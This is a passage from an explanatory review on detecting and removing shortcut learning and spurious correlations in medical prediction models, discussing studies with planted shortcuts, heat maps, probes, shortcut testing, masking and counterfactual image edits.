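The penalty brought no gain because it discourages the use of the symptom, an anti-causal variable, along with the spurious variable. The symptom averages 2 in ill patients and −2 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1, in both the training and the test data. Classifying everyone above zero as ill would therefore be right about 98% of the time in either dataset. In the training data, the symptom and the spurious variable have exactly the same relation to the outcome, so FCI cannot identify which one will become unreliable in the test data.

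The second test used 100 patients from the ALARM simulation, with high blood pressure as the outcome. With a strong causal penalty, the two most important variables were cardiac output and the resistance of the blood vessels, which are the direct causes in ALARM's graph. Experts drew that graph long before the test, so the check is not circular. However, the F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a network without the penalty. Weakening the penalty raised the score to 0.67 by letting the network use variables that are not direct causes.

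Bhasker and colleagues predicted death in hospital for 500 real patients from the SUPPORT study, after removing variables that contained information from the future. The predictor gave weight to the patient's disease group and to how many days the patient had been in hospital before joining the study. The researchers interpret both as robust stand-ins for how ill a patient is. They may be right, but the data include no known causes to check this against, and the test patients came from the same study as the training patients. The number of days in hospital before joining also depends on how the study recruited people, which could differ elsewhere.

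### What extra data would help

Additional data or a better study design can often narrow the possibilities more than algorithms can. Researchers can also use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden common cause, such as frailty, would have to be to explain an association. In the example, pill takers fall three times as often as others. To explain that whole difference, a hidden factor would have to be at least three times as common among pill takers and at least triple the risk of a fall. Frailty is exactly three times as common among pill takers, which is enough only because people who aren't frail never fall in the example. If a factor were linked equally strongly to taking the pill and to falling, both ratios would have to be about 5.4. Doctors can then judge whether such a strong factor could have escaped notice.

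A negative control tests for hidden causes more directly. Pills cannot cause falls that happened before the patient started taking them, so if future pill takers were already falling three times as often as others, something else must explain the difference. If they were not, frailty becomes a less likely explanation, provided that any frailty was already present at the time.

Natural experiments use differences in treatment that arise for reasons unrelated to the patient. The two hospitals in the example qualify if their patients are alike and no other difference between the hospitals, such as the number of handrails, affects falls. In the world where pills are harmful, pill use is 30 percentage points higher at the second hospital and falls are 6 points more common. Dividing 6 by 30 gives the correct answer, which is that taking pills raises a patient's risk of falling by 20 points. In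 the world where frailty is the cause, falls are equally common at both hospitals.

Correcting for selection requires information about the people who are missing from the data. In the ADNI data, men had more education than women, and without background knowledge FCI reported a link between sex and education. In the earlier example about distance from the hospital, where patients were selected because they had enough data, the correction is simple if the selection rates are known. Among healthy people, 10% of those who lived far away and 50% of those who lived nearby had enough data, so each one selected should count ten times if they lived far away and twice if they lived nearby. After a similar correction for ill people, the share who are ill is 20% in both places, the same as in the whole region.

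Measurement errors can make a harmless variable look like a cause even when the real cause is in the data. Suppose the hospital did record frailty but recorded it wrongly for 20% of patients. Among those recorded as frail, 37% of pill takers fall and 23% of others do. Among those recorded as not frail, the rates are 17% and 3%. Adjusting for recorded frailty reduces the apparent effect of pills from 20 percentage points to 14, although the true effect is zero. The PC algorithm would therefore keep the link between pills and falls. If staff carefully examined a few hundred patients, researchers could estimate how often the records are wrong and correct for the errors.

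Sometimes a dataset lacks the real cause, and a model relies on a related variable instead. For example, patients who use a walking stick fall more often because they are frail, and a model may rely heavily on stick use. Measuring muscle strength and balance in some of the patients would show whether stick use still helps predict falls once frailty is known.

Treatment that responds to risk is harder to analyze because it can create a loop: severe illness leads to a higher dose, which changes the severity, which changes the next dose. Records with accurate times let researchers treat Monday's severity and Tuesday's severity as separate variables, so that each variable affects only later ones. Treatment rules can also provide a natural experiment. If doctors give a drug to everyone with a risk score of 10 or more, patients who score just below and just above 10 are nearly the same except for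 the drug.

Finally, when variables measure almost the same thing, methods can rank or select them unpredictably. Haemoglobin and haematocrit both reflect how many red cells the blood contains. In Hou and colleagues' study, NOTEARS-MLP ranked haemoglobin 2nd and haematocrit 10th among the effects of heart failure, whereas DirectLiNGAM ranked them 12th and 7th. The red cell count appears in neither graph, although it had one of the strongest correlations with the score. Invariant causal prediction reports only variables that appear in every passing set, so if either of two such variables is enough to give a stable relation, it reports neither. It is often more sensible to ask whether the group as a whole contains a cause. Separating its members requires an intervention that changes one without changing the other, as dalcetrapib did when it raised HDL cholesterol but not LDL.

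## What do datasets with a deliberately planted shortcut show?

Researchers can build a dataset in which they know that one variable should not matter, even when nobody knows which recorded variables cause the disease. They choose an existing variable, such as the type of scanner, or add one to the images. They then select training images so that this variable nearly always goes with the outcome, and train a predictor on them. Finally, they test the predictor on images where the link is absent (the balanced test set in the portable-scanner example) or reversed (the inverted test set).

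### Patient sex and fluid around the lungs

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) used chest X-rays from CheXpert to predict pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the planted shortcut. Half of the training images showed an effusion and half came from men, but 95% came either from men with an effusion or from women without one.

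The network reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting effusion and two for predicting sex, so even the ordinary version had to learn how X-rays of men and women differ. This may have made the shortcut easier to learn than it would have been for a network trained only to predict effusion.

Müller and Berens used CheXpert's original test images, a balanced selection of them, and an inverted selection in which 95% of the images showed the combinations of sex and effusion that were rare in training. A model trained in the ordinary way had an AUROC of 79% on both the original and balanced sets, but 46% on the inverted set. The original and balanced results are probably the same because sex and effusion are nearly unrelated in the original test images.

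An AUROC of 46% looks as if the network had learned nothing about effusions, but that would be the wrong conclusion. The pairs of patients that AUROC compares fall into three kinds here. If each test set contains equal numbers of men and women, and of patients with and without an effusion, the two results together imply roughly the following:

| Patients in the pair | Share of pairs, balanced set | Share of pairs, inverted set | Ranked correctly |
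|---|---|---|---|
| Man with effusion, woman without | 25% | 0.25% | about 99% |
| Two patients of the same sex | 50% | 9.5% | about 88% |
| Woman with effusion, man without | 25% | 90.25% | about 41% |

Müller and Berens do not report the values in the last column, but the figures they do report limit those values to a narrow range. To reach 79% on the balanced set, the network must have ranked at least about 87% of same-sex pairs correctly. So it could detect effusions, but being male raised the predicted risk by more than an effusion typically did. On a test set with the same 95% link as the training data, its AUROC would have been well above 90%.

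### Which shortcuts networks pick up

In a second task, Müller and Berens trained networks to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. They planted a shortcut, a filter that removes a narrow band of fine detail to imitate equipment noise. Networks trained in the ordinary way had an AUROC of 99% on the original images, 92% on the balanced set and 74% on the inverted one.

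The original test set did not reveal the problem because none of its images had the filter. A shortcut that is the same for every patient cannot change how a predictor ranks them. The inverted result also had a standard deviation of 15 points across the five training runs, so networks trained in the same way can rely on a shortcut to very different degrees.

Müller and Berens then varied the strength of the link from 70% to 98%. They report how much shortcut-removal methods improved on ordinary training, which indirectly measures how much the ordinary network relied on the shortcut. For the eye scans, clear gains appeared only when the link reached 90% to 93%, and they grew to 40 to 50 points at 98%. For the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. One possible reason is that drusen are easier to detect than effusions, so the network benefits less from the shortcut until the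 link is almost perfect.

Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, found that a shortcut only weakly correlated with the disease can still do harm. Their program, SimBA, creates simulated brain scans by deforming a standard MRI scan. The "disease" was a deformation of one region, and the planted shortcut was a deformation of another, present in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. They also generated the same brains without the shortcut and trained networks with the same starting weights on each version, so any difference in the results must come from the shortcut.

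The test images had the same 70/30 link. When the shortcut lay next to the disease region, it raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.7%, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen an improvement. But the network detected disease more often in brains with the second deformation than in brains without it, and this gap was 22 percentage points wider than in the version without the shortcut. The gap in false alarms widened by 20 points. With the shortcut on the other side of the brain, the gaps widened less, by 17 and 12 points.

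The kind of variable matters as well as the strength of the link. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 recorded features of real breast MRI scans. All the patients had invasive breast cancer, and the task was to tell scan slices that show a tumour from slices that don't. For each feature, Won and colleagues took all the tumour slices for training and validation from patients with one value of the feature and all the tumour-free slices from patients with another. For magnet strength, for example, the tumour slices came only from 1.5-tesla scanners and the tumour-free slices only from 3-tesla scanners. The test patients were selected at random, without such a link.

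| Feature tied to the presence of a tumour | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (150 training patients) | 71% | 77% |
| None (600 training patients) | 76% | 82% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Magnet strength | 99% | 52% |
| Image flipped vertically | 100% | 52% |

These figures are for ResNet-50, a standard network, and a second type of network gave a similar pattern. Won and colleagues repeated the magnet and flip experiments ten times with different patients, and test accuracy stayed near 50%. People cannot tell by eye which magnet produced an image, so inspecting the images would not have revealed that shortcut.

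Neither result means that hospitals' breast MRI predictors rely on these features. In the full collection, a patient's tumour slices and tumour-free slices come from the same scanner, so magnet strength is little help in predicting which slices contain a tumour. Won and colleagues created the flip themselves by turning images upside down. They report only a selection of the features they tried, and many others were too rare or too often missing to test. The study therefore shows that some features make much stronger shortcuts than others, but not how common strong shortcuts are.

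The 52% test accuracy for flipped images also needs careful interpretation. The network correctly classified every tumour-free slice but only 4% of the tumour slices. The paper labels these figures as predictive values, but they match the reported accuracy only if they are the percentages of each class classified correctly. The network called nearly every slice tumour-free, as expected if the test images faced the same way as the tumour-free training images. It might still have given tumour slices slightly higher scores than tumour-free ones, which AUROC would detect but accuracy does not.

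### Removing a known shortcut

The simplest remedy is to rebalance the training data. Müller and Berens repeated images of rare combinations, such as women with an effusion, during training to weaken the link between sex and effusion. If 95% of images follow the link, removing it completely requires each rare image to appear about 19 times as often as a common one.

Other methods change what the network stores about an image. One penalizes statistical dependence between the two numbers for effusion and the two for sex. It measures dependence with either distance correlation or mutual information, both of which are zero only when the two sets of numbers are independent. Adversarial training adds a second classifier, trained to predict sex from the stored numbers, and adjusts the network to make that classifier fail. The table shows AUROCs on the original, balanced and inverted test sets, in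 that order.

| Training method | Effusion in chest X-rays | Drusen in eye scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79%, 79%, 46% | 99%, 92%, 74% |
| Rebalancing | 88%, 88%, 84% | 99%, 96%, 90% |
| Adversarial | 83%, 83%, 64% | 99%, 97%, 93% |
| Distance correlation | 79%, 79%, 49% | 99%, 95%, 88% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88%, 88%, 85% | 99%, 99%, 98% |
| Mutual information | 88%, 88%, 85% | 98%, 97%, 97% |

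On the X-rays, almost all of the improvement came from rebalancing. Adding distance correlation gained one more point on the inverted set, which is less than the variation between training runs. On the eye scans, adding it gained 8 points and made the results much more consistent. It also removed more information about sex from the X-ray network. A simple classifier could correctly identify the patient's sex from the effusion numbers in 67% of cases after rebalancing alone, compared with 54% after distance correlation was added, although a network does not necessarily use all the information it stores.

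Distance correlation without rebalancing barely helped on the X-rays. One likely reason is that sex and effusion are strongly dependent in the training data, so even a network that measured both perfectly would be penalized. Rebalancing removes this problem. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the mutual-information penalty has the same problem and reached 85% without rebalancing. Training with the mutual-information penalty took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

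Clinical images can contain several shortcuts at once, and removing one may leave the others in place. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell from a brain scan whether a person was under 51 or over 57. They gave age group a 90% link to the person's sex and another 90% link to the research study that supplied the scan. The ordinary network was 96% accurate with the links intact, 70% with them removed and 27% with them reversed. An earlier method that removes only one shortcut at a time reached 46% on the reversed set.

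Fay and colleagues' new method, which penalises mutual information with both shortcuts, scored 84%, 83% and 83% on the three sets. Rebalancing scored 92%, 87% and 82%. Fay and colleagues emphasise that their method lost the least accuracy between sets, but rebalancing was more accurate on two of the three and only slightly less accurate on the third. Stability alone is a poor goal, because a stripped-down version of the new method was stable at 46%, 54% and 54%, which is no better than guessing. In a chest X-ray task with sex and age as shortcuts, the new method and rebalancing were nearly equal on the balanced and reversed sets. A drawback of rebalancing is that it more than tripled the size of the brain-scan training set.

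Most of these remedies need some patients for whom the shortcut predicts the wrong outcome. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens when there are very few such patients. One of their tasks uses Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. They chose 1,000 images from two hospitals, pinkish from one and more purple from the other, so that the hospital predicted the diagnosis in 98% of them.

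The ordinary network was 99% accurate on the 200 validation images and 55% accurate on a balanced test set of 6,800. Its two validation errors were the only two images of one of the rare combinations, a warning sign hidden by the high overall accuracy.

Delzer and Bender then applied five remedies to the same network. Penalising sensitivity to the tint raised its balanced accuracy from 55% to 81%, while retraining only its last layer on a small balanced set raised it to 63%. In a second version of the dataset, they tied the hospital to the diagnosis only among the cancer images. The ordinary network scored 75% on this version, retraining the last layer was the best method at 82%, and the tint penalty did not help. The settings were chosen using only two validation images of each rare combination, so some of this reversal may be due to chance.

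Of the methods Delzer and Bender compared on nine datasets, the most consistent one alters images until the model's prediction flips. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too, and the images in which it has not become extra training data. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data, so this method had reliable judgements that the other methods lacked.

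### From planted shortcuts to real ones

The links in most of these experiments are stronger than those in many clinical datasets. Müller and Berens defend their 95% link by pointing to a widely used collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays, in which almost all the positive images came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals and periods. Their argument works well for datasets assembled from several sources, but links within one hospital may be weaker. Delzer and Bender used a collection of ovarian follicle images without strengthening any link, and follicle size matched stage of maturity in 82% of them. The ordinary network was 84.5% accurate overall on that task but only 48% on the worst of the four combinations of size and stage. Together with the 70/30 brain scans, this suggests that moderate links can also cause serious errors, though less dramatic ones.

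Another difference is that the experimenters knew which shortcut to look for. Rebalancing requires a label for the shortcut on every training image, and Fay and colleagues list the need to name shortcuts in advance as a limitation of their method. Delzer and Bender also tried software that groups images by which parts of the network contributed to the prediction, hoping the groups would reveal the shortcut. On Camelyon17, it grouped together some images in which a black bar covered part of the picture. By chance, the bar appeared only on images of healthy tissue. A dataset built around one known shortcut therefore contained a second, unplanned one, and removing the tint would have left it in place.

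Fully artificial images give the experimenter more control, but they are simpler than real ones. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that SimBA can plant only local deformations or simulated image artefacts, whereas real scans contain many biases that interact. Researchers can at least make the planted effect less obvious. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) describes a weak version with half the average deformation of the strong one.

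*A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) extends SimBA by letting the user write a causal graph. For instance, the user can specify that age shrinks one brain region, and the program changes that region's volume with an average error of 0.3% to 2.7%. Five causal discovery algorithms tested on such data had difficulty avoiding spurious links, even though the true graph was simple.

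A hospital also learns little about a predictor it already uses by training a new network on a planted shortcut. It can test the existing predictor on balanced and inverted sets built from its own patients, without planting anything. But patients with rare combinations of scanner and diagnosis may be unusual in other ways. For example, a patient without pneumonia who was X-rayed on the portable scanner may have been too ill with something else to walk to the fixed one. A set balanced by scanner could then contain more patients with other lung diseases, and the predictor might do worse on it for that reason.

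Finally, an inverted set can penalise a predictor for using information that is medically relevant. Suppose a disease affects 30% of men and 10% of women in the population where the predictor will be used. A finding on the X-ray has an AUROC of 88% on its own and is equally informative in both sexes. If the finding's values are normally distributed with the same spread in ill and healthy patients, the best way to combine it with sex gives these results:

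| Test set | Finding alone | Finding and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Real population, half men and half women | 88% | 90% |
| Balanced | 88% | 86% |
| Inverted, with a 95% reversed link | 88% | 74% |

The predictor that uses sex performs better on the patients it will be used for, but its score drops 16 points on the inverted set. A drop on such a set shows that the predictor responds to the variable, but whether that is a mistake depends on why the variable and the disease are linked. In Müller and Berens' training data, the link between sex and effusion was mostly artificial, so relying on it that heavily was clearly wrong.

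It is less clear whether size is a spurious variable in the follicle images. Delzer and Bender treat it as a confounder because the number of cell layers defines the stage of maturity. But follicles get larger as they mature, so size is better described as an anti-causal variable, an imperfect sign of the outcome. A predictor that relies on size will make important errors, misclassifying large immature follicles and small growing ones, but the link it has learned is biological.

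## How can one test which variables a trained predictor uses?

Balanced and inverted test sets are useful only if a hospital already suspects a particular variable and has enough patients with the rare combinations. Other tests examine the predictor more directly. The weakest only show which parts of an input seem to matter, and the strongest change one thing in the input and record whether the output changes.

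### Heat maps

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its contribution to a prediction. In a health record, the parts are variables, and the Shapley values in the diabetes example are such scores. In an image, the parts are pixels or patches, and software displays their scores as a coloured heat map over the picture.

The simplest method for images calculates the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a popular method in radiology, is coarser. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied it to a standard network, DenseNet-121. The network's last layer of image features divides an X-ray into a grid of 10 × 10 cells and stores 1,024 numbers for each cell. To score a finding such as pneumonia, the network averages each of the 1,024 numbers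 over the grid, multiplies each average by a learned weight, and adds up the results and a constant. Grad-CAM applies the same weights to each cell separately and keeps only the positive values. Before it drops the negative ones, the values obey

sum over all cells = 100 × (score − constant).

The map divides the score among regions of the picture, so it shows which regions contributed but not what in them the model used. A bright patch over the left lung could come from an infection or from the grainy texture of a portable scanner's images.

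Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heat maps reveal planted shortcuts. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, they put the tag "MGH" on the images of children who had not reached puberty. They also trained networks that used none of these shortcuts.

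They then measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for tagged hand X-rays:

| Attribution method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
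| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it, less strongly, when the network ignored it. This may be because some methods respond to sharp edges in an image whether or not the network uses them. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

A tester who doesn't suspect a tag may never look at a tagged image. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps from the two kinds of network on untagged images. With guided backpropagation, the maps had a similarity of 0.75, so they would have given little warning. With the other three methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that those three methods also fail to reveal an unknown shortcut, although the maps differed considerably on their own similarity scale. That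 conclusion is still reasonable for a hospital, which has no shortcut-free copy of its predictor to compare with. Even if it had one, different maps of untagged hands would be unlikely to make anyone suspect a tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. But its method also compares models that rely on a spurious signal with models that do not.

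Shortcuts that people cannot see are even harder to detect. All four methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) points out that most heat-map analyses assume a visible shortcut, but networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray using features that people do not notice. It proposes replacing image-by-image inspection of the maps with an automated, quantitative analysis.

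Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate a classifier of dog breeds from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). When the classifier relied on a shortcut, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4. People who also saw heat maps gave it a 3, whether or not they had been warned about shortcuts, so the maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only when participants had been warned and saw the results of TCAV, a method that measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user names. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse than these participants.

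Chapagai and colleagues asked whether heat maps can be used to warn of wrong predictions at a new hospital. They trained networks on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the US and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For 57.5% of the 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point on the heat map from one network, DenseNet, lay inside the area that radiologists had outlined. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside that area for 88.8% of findings.

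They also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and found that correct and false alarms had similar maps. This concentration distinguished correct from false alarms with an AUROC of 48% at the NIH and 62% in Hanoi, compared with 65% and 69% for the network's own confidence. Adding the maps to a warning system based on confidence made it slightly worse in Hanoi, because more concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

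This study measured errors of every kind, so it doesn't show how many came from shortcuts. But it does undermine the common assumption that a prediction is sound if the map highlights the right organ. We can't explain the result by saying that the maps ignore what the network has learned, because when Chapagai and colleagues randomised DenseNet's final layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03). *RoentMod* (2025) cites earlier studies that did find this flaw, in which heat maps stayed nearly identical after researchers randomised a network's weights.

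### Probes

A probe tests whether a network's internal numbers contain information about a variable such as age. The tester freezes the network, runs patients' images through it, and trains a simple model to predict the variable from the numbers in one of the network's last layers.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) used a probe to test whether a network trained to detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays also encoded patients' ages. The probe estimated age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age. The effusion network had therefore kept some information about age without being trained to, and the probe achieved about a quarter of the age-trained network's improvement over guessing.

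A network can encode a variable without using it. Suppose the last layer stores two numbers, a for the amount of fluid and b for the patient's age, and the output is 2a + 0b. A probe can recover the age from b, but changing b does not change the output.

Brown and colleagues found a similar separation in real networks. They trained some on a balanced dataset, in which patients with and without effusion had similar ages, and others on a biased one, in which patients with effusion were 11.2 years older on average. They then compared networks from both groups whose probes had errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The odds of detecting an effusion or raising a false alarm changed by an average of about 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by about 47% in those trained on biased data. No one could have used the probe errors to identify which networks treated old and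 young patients differently.

A negative result is not conclusive either, because a simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. This is partly why Cajas and colleagues combined many detectors in their software, ShortKit-ML. The software looks for

I(E; A | Y) > 0,

where E is the network's internal numbers, A is a patient characteristic such as sex, and Y is the diagnosis. The formula means that E contains information about A even among patients with the same diagnosis. It doesn't include the predictor's output, so even unanimous detectors would only show that the network encodes the characteristic.

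Three of the detectors always raise an alarm, but requiring at least seven positives out of 12 removed the false alarms on artificial data. When Cajas and colleagues shifted some of the numbers for one group of patients, this rule detected a shift of 0.5 standard deviations but missed one of 0.2.

The results for real X-rays were weaker than the raw counts suggest. Cajas and colleagues tested four networks on about 1,500 images from MIMIC-CXR, in addition to the CheXpert images. Of 13 detectors, 5 or 6 were positive for sex and 5 for age and for race, never a majority. Without the three detectors that always raise an alarm, 2 to 4 of the remaining 10 were positive for sex, and 2 or 3 for age and race.

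A probe provides strong separate evidence for sex, which it identified with an F1 score of 0.99 on one of the networks, RAD-DINO. But no probe found race in any of the networks. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks store race in a more diffuse form that other detectors can pick up, but false alarms would also produce this pattern. For RAD-DINO on MIMIC-CXR, only two of the 10 detectors were positive for race. One of them gave false alarms on all artificial data with 512 numbers per image, and RAD-DINO produces 768 per image. The evidence for race therefore depends on the other detector, which looks for clusters of patients.

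Combining detectors also loses detail. In every network, exactly the same detectors were positive for age as for race. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to the yes-or-no thresholds, which hide differences in signal strength.

### Changing how much the network knows about age

Brown and colleagues' main method, shortcut testing, is based on the idea that if a network uses age as a shortcut, changing how strongly it encodes age should change how fair its predictions are for patients of different ages. They therefore trained a set of networks that encode age to different degrees.

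Each network has a shared part that turns the X-ray into internal numbers, and two small "heads" that use these numbers. One head predicts the disease and the other predicts age. During training, the computer calculates the direction in which to adjust each weight to reduce the error of each head. It adjusts the weights of the shared part by

− step size × (gradient of the disease error + λ × gradient of the age error).

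If λ is zero, the age head does not affect the shared part, and the network learns as usual. If λ is positive, the shared part also learns to represent age. If λ is negative, the shared part changes to make age harder to predict, while the age head is still trained to predict it. Using a negative λ is called gradient reversal, a common way to implement the adversarial training described earlier.

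Brown and colleagues trained five networks at each of 25 values of λ, 125 in total. For every network, they measured how well a probe could predict age and how much the network's errors depended on age. The second measure, called separation, uses two curves plotted against age, one for the chance of detecting the disease in patients who have it and one for the chance of a false alarm in patients who don't. It is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring sign. A value of zero means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age, and a value of 0.02 means that the odds change by about 22% per decade.

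Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the probe's error and separation. A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age were fairer, which suggests a shortcut. The table shows the results for pleural effusion:

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUROC of ordinary networks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 88% | −0.22 |
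| Biased | 11.2 years | 90% | −0.67 |
| Balanced | about zero | 88% | 0.12 (not significant) |

The test gave the strongest signal where the researchers had strengthened the link between age and disease, and no clear signal where they had removed it. In the biased data, the networks that encoded the least information about age had separation values about half those of the ordinary networks, with only slightly lower AUROCs.

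The method also detected a shortcut in networks trained to find an enlarged heart in CheXpert images. Networks that better encoded whether the patient was Black or White tended to have more unequal error rates for the two groups (correlation 0.47). Some networks in this family had more equal error rates than the ordinary ones and were just as accurate.

Skin photographs gave a different result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions, and the networks encoded age and missed acne more often in older patients. But the correlation between age encoding and this unfairness was only −0.18 and not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main problem. They list other possible reasons for such unfairness, including too few training examples from some groups and diseases whose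 appearance varies between groups.

Whether the test finds a shortcut depends partly on how many networks one trains. The correlation for effusion in the original data, which counted as a shortcut, was −0.22, hardly stronger than the −0.18 for acne, which did not count as one. The acne correlation would have been significant if it had stayed the same with twice as many networks. Brown and colleagues say that the method detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its strength.

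Gradient reversal can also remove useful information along with age. In the original effusion data, networks that encoded age less strongly tended to be less accurate, and a general loss of accuracy alone could change separation. Brown and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding networks with an AUROC below 80%. They warn that the test is unreliable if changing λ does not produce a wide range of age encoding or if some patient groups are too small to measure fairness well.

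A hospital that has bought a predictor would have difficulty using shortcut testing, mainly because the test examines a training procedure rather than the finished predictor. It requires the training data, patients' ages or other characteristics, and enough computing power to train the network repeatedly. If the test finds a shortcut, the hospital's predictor probably relies on it too, since it was trained by the same procedure.

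### Hiding part of the image

A tester can apply masking to a trained predictor without retraining it. The tester covers the part of the image where the disease should be visible, such as the lungs, and runs the predictor again. If the predictor still detects pneumonia, it must be using something else. The tester then covers everything except the lungs.

The portable-scanner example shows why both tests are necessary. The predictor that combined the scanner with the real sign had an AUROC of 98%. Suppose it detects the scanner only from a label in the corner of the image and the sign only from the lungs. Hiding the lungs lowers the AUROC only to 95%, because the scanner label is still visible, so the lungs appear to contribute just 3 points. But hiding the corner leaves an AUROC of 85%, which shows that the lungs contain a lot of information. The drop from hiding one region understates that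 region's importance if another region can replace it.

LIME, an attribution method that Chapagai and colleagues also tested, automates masking. It divides an image into patches, blacks out different combinations of them in 1,000 copies, and fits a simple model to estimate each patch's effect on the output. LIME was no better than Grad-CAM at warning of false alarms. For DenseNet's false alarms, the concentration of LIME's scores on the chest had an AUROC of 50% at the NIH, 41% at Stanford and 60% in Hanoi.

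It can be hard to decide where the disease ends when masking an image. Chapagai and colleagues used software to outline the lungs and heart to measure how much of a heat map fell on the chest. They extended the outline downwards because a simple one would have cut across the recesses where pleural fluid collects. A tester who hid only the area inside the simple outline could leave some of the fluid visible and then mistake a correct diagnosis of effusion for a shortcut. Even the extended outline missed an average of 3.7% of the area radiologists had marked on the NIH images.

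The mask itself can also provide a clue. If it follows the edge of the lungs, its shape still shows whether a lung is small or has collapsed. A black shape may also distort the output of a predictor trained without such shapes, or resemble something in its training data. In Delzer and Bender's tissue images, black bars happened to appear only on healthy tissue, so a network trained on those images could learn to associate any black area with healthy tissue.

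To avoid giving the predictor unfamiliar images, a researcher could train a new network on images with the lungs hidden. If the new network predicts pneumonia well, the background contains a potential shortcut. But this doesn't show that the original predictor used the shortcut, since it may have relied on the lungs.

Masking is also of little use against shortcuts spread over the whole image. A scanner's noise and contrast affect the lungs as much as the background, so covering either leaves the shortcut visible in the other.

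### Editing one thing

A counterfactual edit changes only the suspected variable in an image. Adebayo and colleagues used a simple version to check that their networks relied on the planted signals before testing the heat maps. They took untagged images that the network had not classified as "before puberty", added the tag, and counted how many moved to that class. They accepted a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of images changed class, and as ignoring all the signals if each signal caused fewer than 10% to change.

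When a shortcut is known and visible, this test is easier to interpret than the heat maps it was used to check. Each image serves as its own comparison, so differences between patients cannot explain the result. A change in the output shows directly that the variable has what Raskutti and colleagues call functional relevance.

Simple editing software can add a tag to the corner of an X-ray, but it can't realistically change the patient's sex or make a disease look more advanced. Researchers make these changes with generative models, which learn from many images how to produce new ones. A tester gives the generative model an X-ray and a description of the desired change, then compares the predictor's outputs for the original and edited images. RoentMod modifies chest X-rays in this way to find and correct shortcuts.

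The main danger is that the edit changes more than the tester intended. *RoentMod* notes that earlier text-guided systems produced accurate counterfactual images but also hallucinated (invented) details, and that radiologists had not evaluated the images. A generative model can also learn the same spurious correlations as the predictor. If most X-rays of pneumothorax in its training data show a chest drain, a request to add a pneumothorax may add a drain as well. A predictor that recognises only drains would then give a higher output, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had detected the pneumothorax.

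Suppose a tester edits X-rays of men to look like X-rays of women, and the average predicted risk of heart failure falls from 30% to 22%. The edits also narrow the heart, so the drop could come from heart width, from other signs of sex, or from both. The tester then makes a second set of edits to the original X-rays, narrowing the heart by the same amount and changing nothing else. If these edits lower the average risk to 24%, the narrower heart accounts for 6 of the 8 percentage points, assuming the two effects add up. Only the remaining 2 points could come from other signs of sex. Radiologists can help by checking the edited images for unintended changes.

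A tester can change one entry in a health record without accidentally changing anything else, but the edited record may describe an impossible patient. For example, halving the haemoglobin but not the haematocrit makes the two values contradict each other, because both reflect the amount of red cells. The predictor has probably never seen such a combination, so its output may be little evidence of how it treats real patients. Changing both values together avoids this problem, but then the tester cannot tell which of the two the predictor uses.

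### Sensitivity ratios

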